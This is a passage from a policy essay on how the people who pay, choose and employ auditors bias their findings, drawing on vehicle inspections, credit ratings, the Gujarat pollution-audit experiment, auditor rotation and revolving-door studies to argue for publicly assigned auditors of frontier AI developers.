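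Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a customer's repair business matters much more to a garage than losing the test fee. Servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of such income as gross profit. The inspectors had little to gain from passing cars, since they earned hourly wages and undercover investigators had rarely found them taking bribes. Inspectors who changed jobs also tended to adopt the pass rate of their new garage, which suggests that leniency was the garage's policy rather than the inspector's personal failing.

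Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after Bennett and colleagues adjusted for its model, age and mileage. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each additional competitor reduced the number of failures by slightly more than 1 per cent.

Garages in crowded areas might pass more cars for other reasons, such as learning tricks from their neighbours. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at sites where organisations such as police departments and electricity companies test only their own fleets. These sites have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition also made little difference to luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. New garages, which still had to build up a clientele, responded most strongly to competition. This was not a randomised experiment,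 but the whole pattern is hard to explain unless customers were shopping for a pass.

New York already had two of the safeguards that reformers often propose, a fixed fee and official checks. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of test sites, at least one for each site, and revoked 66 licences. Garages still had an interest in pleasing car owners, because owners could take their cars to another garage.

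### Who pays for credit ratings

A company that issues bonds usually chooses and pays the agencies that rate them, and a better rating lets it borrow more cheaply. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. As Duflo and colleagues summarise the 2011 study, the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different rating methods could explain a gap between the agencies, but they would not easily explain why it was wider where more business was at stake.

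Griffin and Tang found a similar problem inside a single agency. The team that monitored complex mortgage-related securities after they were rated judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

More competition did not help either. An extra agency gives issuers another firm to hire, and Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market. Bennett and colleagues liken this result to their own.

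Having investors pay the rating agency is only a partial remedy. Investors want an accurate rating before they buy a bond, but once they own it they may prefer a flattering one. And because anyone who sees a rating can use it without paying, an investor-paid agency may struggle to earn enough to do thorough work.

### Gujarat's strict rules on paper

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, had an audit system that looked demanding. Since 1996, a scheme introduced by its High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured its pollution and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

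The rules already included many of the usual safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Each audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year and had to renew its certificate every two years. The board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and void that auditor's reports on other plants. Plants that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity.

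But plants still chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors cannot have taken all the required readings. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them, but the court refused.

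### The Gujarat experiment

In 2009 Duflo and colleagues and the board began a two-year trial on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
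- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

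Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants in the old system, so the researchers could check the ordinary reports. About 56 per cent of the colleges' readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85 per cent. The auditors had therefore falsely reported compliance in roughly 29 per cent of cases.

Readings of airborne particles show how auditors misreported pollution. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. More than half the plants were over the limit. Others were far cleaner than their auditors had reported, and a wish to please the client cannot explain that. The auditors had probably not measured those plants and had written down a number that was unlikely to attract attention. It was hard to tell leniency from neglect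 in these reports, because an auditor who has already decided what to report has no reason to pay for the test.

In the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 in 100 readings. Better auditors joining the scheme does not fully explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the market had made the auditors dishonest, and that most of them could do honest work when it was in their financial interest.

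Some distortion remained in the reformed system. Auditors reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks. In both systems, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, possibly including the dirtiest ones.

### Did honest reports reduce pollution?

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system accounted for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

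The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. Moderately dirty plants had little reason to clean up, because they had little to fear from an honest report. Among plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, fewer than 10 per cent of the board's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off utilities. For plants at more than ten times the limit, the figure was over 70 per cent.

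A parallel trial supports this reading. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the researchers' funder, gives early results from plants that the board inspected about four times a year instead of two. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but punishment was still several steps away, and the plants' pollution did not fall significantly.

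Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leave out some of the plants' cleanup spending.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment does not show which part of the reform caused the 80 per cent fall, because every plant in the reformed system got the whole package. A legislature that copies only one part cannot expect the same result.

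Accuracy pay may have improved reporting. Reported pollution in the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began. But the bonus started for all these auditors at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed to the jump. The backchecks probably helped too. Late in the trial, audit firms with a recently backchecked client began to report more accurately at plants in the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there too.

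The parts also depend on one another. Without backchecks, a better-paid auditor could keep the money and still invent the readings. Backchecks would be less effective if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the tests. The New York garages support part of this argument, since a fixed price did not produce strict tests while owners chose the tester. I would be surprised if random assignment were unnecessary, but the experiment does not prove that it is needed.

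### What Gujarat did next

The board adopted much of the reform. 3ie, the non-profit that helped fund the research, reports that the board's revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, adds that software has assigned auditors since March 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Plants now pay a fixed price themselves. Neither account specifies whether the permanent scheme includes the accuracy bonus, the part of the reform with the clearest separate evidence in its favour. The board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

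The permanent scheme received a less favorable review. In a 2022 report on air pollution in the state, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national public auditor, examined audit reports on 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. Only six of them assessed the total quantity of pollution that a plant emitted, and five of those six got it wrong. Some readings did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The board had not raised the missing data with the auditors, and it did not publish the reports. It was also short of staff because the state had abolished 223 of its posts in 2018 while its workload grew.

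This review suggests that a regulator can fix how it selects auditors and still make poor use of their work. It did not measure false reporting, and pollution can vary between two honest visits, so the review does not show that the old dishonesty returned.

India's national government has since adopted random assignment too. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change requires a "random assignment method" in its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 and leaves fees to later guidelines. But two other provisions in the rules refer to audits that a project's owner assigns. Unless the guidelines rule this out, some owners may continue to choose their auditors.

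### South Korea's assigned auditors

South Korea's financial authorities have long had the power to designate financial auditors for companies that show warning signs, an exception to direct hiring that Duflo and colleagues overlooked when they wrote that they knew of none. Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi reported in 2009 that companies with designated auditors had lower discretionary accruals (accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better) than companies that chose their own. The comparison is weaker than Gujarat's because the authorities did not designate auditors at random. An auditor may be stricter with a company because it is under suspicion, whoever made the appointment.

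After an accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding, South Korea extended designation to companies with no warning signs. Under a law that took effect in November 2018, a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept a designated one for the next three. The company still pays, and it negotiates the fee with an auditor it cannot refuse. Companies have complained of much higher fees. Some of the increase may pay for work that auditors used to skip, but some may reflect the auditor's stronger bargaining position, a problem Gujarat avoided by setting a fixed fee.

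South Korea's three-year terms do give a financial auditor more time to learn a client's books than a new draw every year would. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this learning takes a long time. Longer terms would probably also help an evaluator who has to learn a developer's training methods and internal tools.

### Illinois leaves the choice to the developer

Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) requires the developer to "retain" the auditor and allows the developer to pay for the audit. It covers developers of the largest models whose yearly revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500m.

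The Act protects the auditor's independence mainly in two ways. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not let the audit's result determine whether or how much it pays. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the staff involved.

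These rules prohibit the crudest arrangements, such as a developer owning shares in its auditor or paying a bonus for a clean report. But the Act's audit provisions would not have stopped the developer in the $2m example above from paying the strict firm in full and then giving the next year's contract to a rival. Since the Act expressly permits payment, an auditor's hope of being rehired presumably does not count as a financial interest.

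The table compares the Act's audit provisions with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| How the fee is set | By the market, often below the cost of testing | Flat rate, then linked to accuracy | By agreement, but never linked to the result |
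| Repeat tests | None for the auditor to expect | 20% of readings, unannounced | None required |
| Limit on consecutive audits | Three years | Random assignment instead | None |

On these points, Illinois is closer to Gujarat's old system, which produced false reports in 29 per cent of cases, than to the one that corrected them. It even lacks the old system's three-year limit. Its rate of false reporting can't be assumed to be the same, though, because Gujarat's auditors were small, poorly paid firms that seldom faced scrutiny, while the first auditors of frontier AI will work in public view and may value their reputations more.

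The developer also influences what the auditor checks. Illinois requires each large developer to write its own safety framework, and the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including its duty to follow that framework. A developer could write vague commitments and choose an auditor who reads them generously. It may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. There are good security reasons for these limits, but they make the audit harder for others to repeat. The developer must publish the report, with some redactions.

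The Act's penalties are small relative to the stakes. According to Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for later ones. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500m, $3m is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue.

The legislature has time to improve the arrangement before the audits begin in 2028. The simplest change would be for a state agency to keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer and set the fee. The developer could still pay the bill.

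The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser still, because it calls for outside assessors without defining independence. A developer could presumably satisfy it with an assessor that Illinois would disqualify, such as a firm in which the developer owns shares.

### Levies, pools and insurers

One way to end the auditee-pays model in AI is to charge developers a levy and have a regulator pay auditors from the pooled money. This is close to the Gujarat experiment, and it means an auditor's income no longer depends on satisfying the developer. But it gives the regulator the power over auditors that the developer used to have. An agency that wants to avoid controversy could favour lenient auditors, and one that wants a larger budget could favour auditors likely to report alarming findings. Random assignment protects against both, provided there are enough qualified firms to draw from.

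A regulator that runs a pool of auditors also has to set their fees. In Gujarat, the researchers could base a flat fee on the board's standard charges for taking samples, because most of the plants were textile factories with similar needs. AI models differ much more, so a single fee for a minor update and a major new model would be too high for the first and encourage superficial testing of the second. The regulator could instead set an hourly rate and a minimum number of hours, although auditors would then have a reason to work slowly.

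In Gujarat's present system, the regulator assigns the auditor and the plant pays a fixed price. This is easier to introduce because it needs no new public fund, and it protects auditors from a legislature that might cut the budget after an unwelcome report. But money still passes from the audited firm to the auditor, which makes an extra payment easier to disguise. That risk seems tolerable if someone repeats a sample of the auditor's tests.

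A more ambitious alternative is to have insurers hire the auditors. If a developer had to carry insurance against harm from its models, its insurer, unlike a New York garage, would lose money if the auditor missed a serious fault. However, the insurer would bear losses only up to the policy limit. Illinois defines catastrophic risk partly as a risk of more than $1bn in damage from a single incident. An insurer with a $100m policy has no financial reason to distinguish a $100m accident from a $10bn one. Developers could also shop for an insurer with undemanding auditors, especially while too few accidents have happened to show which insurers have set their prices too low.

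On present evidence, I think the best starting point is to have a public body assign auditors, to regulate their fees, and to repeat tests without notice. Insurance could add a useful second check on ordinary harms, but it is a poor substitute for these measures where the possible damage far exceeds what any insurer would cover.

### Paying auditors to catch violations can backfire

A public body that pays auditors must also decide what to reward. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, argue that paying auditors for each violation they find can undermine the whole system. They model a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must use licensed private regulators. Each regulator either invests in good tests or saves the money. Companies see what the regulator chose and then decide whether to develop their models safely.

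Suppose that good tests cost a regulator 1 unit per company and that the government pays it a bounty only for the unsafe companies it catches. If the tests are good enough to make companies behave safely, the regulator earns no bounty and loses 1 unit per company. It would do better to stop testing, but then companies could behave unsafely again without being caught.

A flat payment does not solve the problem either, since a lazy regulator would collect it too. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays regulators unless it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. If the payment is 4 units, a diligent regulator whose companies all behave safely keeps 3 after spending 1 on tests. A lazy one keeps 4 if the government doesn't notice what it missed, and gets nothing if the government does. Diligence therefore pays better only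 if the government notices more than a quarter of such failures. With a payment of 2 units, it would have to notice more than half.

Larger payments thus make up for weaker government checks, but Bova and colleagues warn against making them too large. In their model, strong incentives also lead regulators to slow down companies whose products carry little risk. They still find that a regulatory market balances safety against needless delay better than direct government regulation does. That conclusion is tentative because it comes from a simplified model with no data from real regulators.

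Gujarat's bonus avoided the problem with bounties by rewarding agreement with the backcheck, so auditors earned as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as a dirty one. It also depended on someone else taking a second reading, much as vigilant incentives depend on the government discovering what a regulator missed.

The model leaves out the problem that New York's garages faced. It matches companies with regulators, so no company can leave a strict regulator for a lenient one. In a real market where developers could choose their regulator, that choice alone might make vigilant incentives fail. The government in the model pays regulators for each company they oversee, so a diligent regulator that no developer hired would earn nothing.

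## Rotating inspectors and audit firms

A developer that hires its own auditor can reward leniency by hiring the same firm again. Rotation, a compulsory change of overseer after a fixed period, limits how long this can continue. Rotation is seldom enough on its own. For example, Gujarat's old audit system had a three-year limit, and auditors still filed false reports.

### Who moves, and who knows when

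Rotation can replace a person or a whole firm. A public agency may send a different inspector to a site. An audit firm may replace the lead partner, the senior accountant who runs the audit and answers for the report, while most of the team stays. In other cases, the client must hire a different firm. A new inspector or partner disrupts friendships and habits, but an audit firm that only changes partners keeps the contract and may still renew it. Its income from the client is interrupted only when the client changes firms. State and federal examiners take turns examining some American banks, so the agency changes as well as the person.

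Rotation can follow a fixed or random schedule. Under a fixed three-year term, both sides know which year is the last and that the client can't offer a renewal after it. If an inspector instead has a one-in-three chance of reassignment each year, her average stay is also three years, but neither side can count on another year, so doing a favour in exchange for a later one is risky from the start. Random timing also stops a company from holding back a doubtful product until the date it knows a strict inspector will leave.

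### Less time to collude, less knowledge of the client

Lennox (2014), in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, illustrates the financial argument for rotation with simple figures. An auditor who earns $10 a year in profit from a client, and expects to keep the client for ten years, has $100 to lose by annoying it. A rule that forces a change after five years reduces that to $50.

Rotation can also make an auditor's failures more likely to come to light, because the next auditor may find what the last one missed or ignored. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, call the resulting pressure to work carefully an "embarrassment effect".

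But each rotation also loses knowledge. Much of what an auditor learns about one client is useless at the next, so an auditor with a short term has less reason to learn it. For an AI evaluator, that knowledge might include which of a developer's logs are incomplete and which internal tools can switch off a safeguard. Arruñada and Paz-Ares (1997) argued in *Mandatory Rotation of Company Auditors* that this loss raises the cost of audits and probably lowers their quality. They also thought rotation could weaken auditors' incentives to be independent, at least for auditors with diversified business.

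### What a new inspector finds

Florida's restaurant inspectors work for the state and don't depend on restaurants for business, yet they report fewer violations as they get to know a restaurant. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after adjusting for some inspectors being stricter than others. They think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. If so, rotation helps against inattention as well as collusion, but the benefit starts to fade on the new inspector's second visit.

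Factory audits show a smaller effect. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory and allowed for factories tending to fix faults over time. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer violations (6.2 instead of 6.5). The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably didn't send returning auditors to the factories that had improved most. The effect may be smaller than in Florida because most of these audits had at least two auditors, and a newcomer could notice what a returning colleague overlooked.

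Who paid for an audit and how well the auditors were trained mattered more than whether an auditor had been there before. Audits found 0.6 fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid instead of the buyer, twice the difference made by a returning auditor. Teams found about one more violation when their best-trained member had taken nine in-house courses rather than two. A rotation rule that replaces a well-trained auditor with a poorly trained one could therefore reduce the number of violations found. Rotation could also raise the price of audits, since managers at several audit companies told Short and colleagues that audits go faster when the same people return.

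Neither study had an independent measure of the true number of violations like the one the backchecks provided in Gujarat. Some of a newcomer's extra findings could be trivial matters that an experienced inspector had rightly ignored.

### Bribery between strangers

In 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts exposed to corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn, mostly with students. In each of 30 rounds, a participant playing a firm could send up to 9 "talers" to one playing an official, who received triple the amount if she accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision and a harmful one. The harmful decision gave the firm 20 talers more, cost the official 6 and took 3 from each of the other 16 people in the session. Accepting a payment also exposed both players to a 0.3 per cent risk of losing everything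 they had earned.

Abbink reshuffled the pairs every round, whereas the 18 pairs in an earlier experiment had stayed together for all 30 rounds. With reshuffling, the average offer fell 44 per cent, from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of rounds that ended in a harmful decision fell 67 per cent, from 43.3 to 14.3 per cent. Harmful decisions fell further than offers because officials also became less likely to return the favour when a firm offered money.

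Later experiments broadly agree that rotation reduces corruption among officials, but disagree about whether it deters firms from offering bribes. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour for any bribe they took. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

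These experiments are good evidence that bribery depends partly on a continuing relationship. They can't show whether reducing bribery through rotation is worth losing an inspector's knowledge of the firm, because officials in the Bonn experiment needed no such knowledge to choose between their two options.

### Italy's nine-year limit

Italy has by far the most studied system of mandatory audit firm rotation. A 1975 decree introduced the rule, which came to cover all listed companies in the mid-1980s. Until 2006, a company appointed an audit firm for three years, could renew the appointment twice, and then had to hire a different firm. Most companies kept the same firm for the full nine years.

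If the hope of renewal makes auditors lenient, they should become stricter in their final three-year term, when no renewal is possible. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2013) found this pattern in the accounts of Italian listed companies from 1985 to 2004. Companies made more cautious accounting adjustments and recognised losses sooner in the auditor's final term.

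*Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) found less favourable results. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of firm than in later years. Fees also rose overall. Outgoing firms charged 7 per cent more than normal in their final year. Incoming firms worked 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year and charged 16 per cent less, but their later fees more than recovered the discount.

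Both studies can be right, because both report better audits late in a firm's nine years than early. They differ over the cause. If auditors improve because they learn about the client, rotation loses that knowledge. But if they improve because they no longer need to please the client to win renewal, a single long term would be better than three short ones. One study compared the last term with the earlier two and the other compared the first term with the later ones, so neither separates the two causes cleanly.

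Disciplinary records give some support to the learning explanation. Of the audit partners whom Italy's stock market regulator suspended, 58 per cent were in their firm's first three years with the client. If the length of the relationship made no difference, the figure should have been closer to a third. In 2006 Italy replaced the renewable terms with a single nine-year appointment, so audit firms no longer competed for renewal but clients still had to change firms.

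Italian companies must also change their lead audit partner, originally after six years. Horton and colleagues used data from 2006 to 2012 to separate the effects of changing partner from those of changing firm. Their measures of suspicious accounting adjustments were 26 to 36 per cent lower after a change of partner, and a change of firm brought no further improvement. Share prices also followed reported earnings more closely after a change of partner, but less closely after a change of firm.

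This evidence may not justify rotating partners alone, because Italian partners knew that a rival firm would eventually inherit their files and may have taken more care for that reason. Horton and colleagues point to a 2018 study by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, which found no benefit from partner rotation in the United States, where the audit firm can stay indefinitely. Without an Italian period in which only partners rotated, researchers can't tell whether the benefit came from partner rotation itself or from the expectation that the firm would be replaced.

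### Europe adopts firm rotation and America drops it

The European Union's 2014 audit regulation, in effect since June 2016, requires listed companies to change audit firm after ten years, or after twenty if they invite competing bids. An earlier proposal had set the limit at six years. The longer limit preserves auditors' knowledge of the company but does little to weaken their incentive to please it, because a firm in the third year of a possible twenty could still lose 17 years of fees. The Italian studies are only indirect evidence about the regulation's effects, since they cover years before it applied, under a shorter limit.

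The United States requires a new lead audit partner every five years but lets the firm stay. In August 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates company auditors, asked for comments on compulsory firm rotation. Companies and accounting firms objected strongly. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted by 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring it, as the Journal of Accountancy reported. The bill never got past a Senate committee, but in February 2014 the board's chairman said the board was no longer actively pursuing the project, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project*. Because political opposition ended the proposal, its failure is not evidence that rotation doesn't work. Some narrower American rules do require rotation. California, for example, makes companies switch every six years to a new firm to verify their greenhouse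 gas emissions.

Several other governments adopted firm rotation and then abandoned it, and Lennox found their reasons unpersuasive. Singapore suspended its rule for local banks during the 2008 financial crisis because changing auditors seemed too expensive, although weak audits tend to come to light in a crisis. Spain dropped its nine-year limit before any company had been forced to change auditors. South Korea ended its seven-year limit in 2009 and later turned to assigning auditors.

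### Market concentration, and why the studies disagree

The European Commission also hoped that rotation would make the audit market more competitive. In Italy, however, the largest international firms still audited more than 90 per cent of listed companies after about two decades of compulsory rotation. A company that must leave one large firm can hire another, though its choice may be narrow. NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won’t push on audit rotation* reports that American accountants warned some companies would struggle to find a suitable replacement. More competition would not necessarily improve audits either. Lennox warns that frequent bidding could push fees down and lead firms to test less, and the New York garages became more lenient as they faced more competitors.

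Researchers disagree about audit quality partly because they can't observe it. Most infer it from accounting adjustments, which also change when a business grows or gets into trouble. Many studies cover companies that chose to change auditor, and some of those companies may have been looking for a more lenient one. Other studies use the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors in 2002, but these studies also contradict one another. The new auditors also had an unusual reason to be careful, because their predecessor was in disgrace.

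*The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015) concluded that research had not shown the benefits of mandatory firm rotation to outweigh the costs. An institute of EY, one of the largest audit firms, published the review, and the accounting profession has a stake in whether rotation is required. The conclusion is still a fair description of the evidence on firm rotation. The evidence for changing individual inspectors is stronger, though the measured gains are modest.

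### Three audit firms and five developers

Frontier AI would be a hard case for rotating audit firms because so few firms could do the work. Suppose, for illustration, that only three firms can audit frontier developers, and the law makes every developer change firms every three years. If each developer divides its audits evenly among the three, a firm that leaves can expect to return after six years.

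The table shows how much profit a firm could lose over the next 18 years by writing a strict report at the end of its term.

| What the strict report puts at risk | Profit at risk over 18 years |
|---|---|
| This client, with no rotation rule | $9m |
| This client, if the firm can never return | Nothing |
| This client, if the firm returns for every third term | $3m |
| An average firm's share of all five clients, with or without rotation | $15m |

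Even with rotation, the firm still has a reason to please a client it is about to leave, because it expects to return. A third of the original $9m remains at risk, or about a quarter if the firm discounts future profits by 10 per cent a year.

The other developers matter more. The three firms share the $2.5m a year earned from the five audits, whoever audits whom. If developers avoid any firm with a reputation for strictness, each firm has on average $15m at risk, and rotation does not reduce that figure. A developer could comply with the law indefinitely by alternating between the two more lenient firms.

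The embarrassment effect would also be weaker. Because the three firms would regularly take over one another's clients, a firm that exposed a rival's lenient report could expect the rival to do the same to it. The firms might therefore learn to overlook one another's lapses without discussing it. They would resemble Hurwicz's three guards, who could share the treasure they were supposed to watch.

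Abbink's results don't remove this worry. He also used small groups, drawing each player's partners from a pool of only three, but he didn't tell the players this, and they had reason to think the pool was larger. Audit firms would know how many rivals and clients they had.

Gietzmann and Sen argued in 2002 that firm rotation is worth its cost only in thin markets, where a few clients matter greatly to each auditor. They were right that auditors are tempted to go easy on such clients. In the example, one developer provides 60 per cent of an average firm's audit profit. Rotation is most necessary in a market with so few clients, but this market also has few audit firms, which makes rotation less effective.

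A longer ban on returning would help. If a departing firm had to stay away for six years, each developer would have only one eligible firm at every handover after the first, so it could no longer punish strictness by hiring someone else. But that firm could charge whatever it wanted, so a regulator would have to set the fee. If the firm had a conflict of interest or went out of business, the developer would have no lawful auditor. Within nine years, all three firms would also have worked inside all five developers, which would increase the chances of a leak.

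### Keeping the firm and changing the people

In such a small market, it is probably better to keep the audit firm and rotate its staff. The firm would keep its test tools, records and secure access. If it replaced a third of the team each year, each member would serve three years, and two-thirds would always know the developer's systems. Newcomers would bring the attention that Jin and Lee found in new inspectors. The firm could choose the departing members at random, so the developer couldn't tell which members were worth winning over.

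Rotating staff does not remove an audit firm's interest in keeping the contract. New staff at a lenient firm might soon adopt its habits, as New York's car inspectors tended to do when they changed garages. A public body should therefore appoint the firm, either for a single long term, like Italy's nine years, or by assignment. The regulator should also be able to replace the firm early if its managers press staff to soften findings, because new staff would face the same pressure. Changing firms regularly would become more useful if enough capable firms entered the market that a departing firm could no longer count on returning.

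## Job moves between overseers and the companies they oversee

Even if a public body appoints the audit firm and the firm's staff rotate, an evaluator may hope to work for a developer she tests. Commentators call job moves between overseers and industry the revolving door, and pay drives many of them. For example, an examiner at the United States Patent and Trademark Office typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, while a law firm may pay a patent attorney as much as $160,000 to start.

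Economists have two rival hypotheses about how the prospect of a job at a company she oversees affects an overseer's work. The "rent-seeking" hypothesis is that she goes easy on companies that might hire her. The "human capital" hypothesis is that employers want expertise, so she works harder and shows her skill by being tough.

If overseers trade leniency for jobs, they should favour their future employers over other companies, especially when those employers are recruiting. If overseers try to win jobs by showing their skill, those who leave should have done tougher or more accurate work than those who stay. One overseer may do both, by being strict with every company except the one she wants to join. Comparing leavers with stayers can also mislead, because able people get more job offers whether or not they work harder to impress employers.

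### Patent examiners favoured their future employers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied 1,023,669 patent applications that the US patent office decided between 2001 and 2015. The office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random within each technical speciality, so examiners cannot favour a firm by choosing its best applications.

Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6 to 17.6 per cent) higher for firms that later hired them. The lowest estimate accounts for differences in examiners' generosity and in the quality of firms' applications. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents.

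Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer. Fondness for one particular firm could explain why they favoured that employer, but wouldn't by itself explain why they favoured firms nearby. The wider pattern fits someone who wants to work in a certain place and doesn't know which firm will have a vacancy. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Only examiners who later left favoured firms near their old universities.

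Tabakovic and Wollmann note that an unspoken understanding, or just a social norm, would produce the same evidence as an explicit bargain.

### SEC lawyers who left were often tougher

Many lawyers leave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, for firms that defend companies against it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31 per cent had joined private law firms.

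The study measured the toughness of SEC lawyers' enforcement by the damages collected, whether there were also criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who left for any law firm won higher damages in cases where damages were collected, but otherwise did not differ from their colleagues. The result was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that specialised in SEC cases. For each additional case in the sample that the new employer had defended, damages were 28 per cent higher, criminal proceedings 6.8 per cent more likely and a charge against the chief executive 7.4 per cent more likely.

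Ability may account for some of this, though deHaan and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for each lawyer's likelihood of leaving. They also found signs of leniency. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, some outcomes were weaker for those who worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or whose new firms had many former SEC staff.

A more serious gap is that the data begin only once the SEC has filed a civil case, so they would miss a lawyer who persuaded her colleagues to drop an investigation. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in heavily publicised cases, which the SEC would find hard to drop, and found no sign of softer treatment. This is some reassurance, but a favour would be easiest to hide in a decision not to bring a case.

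### Credit analysts did both

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared credit analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but not those of other firms they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

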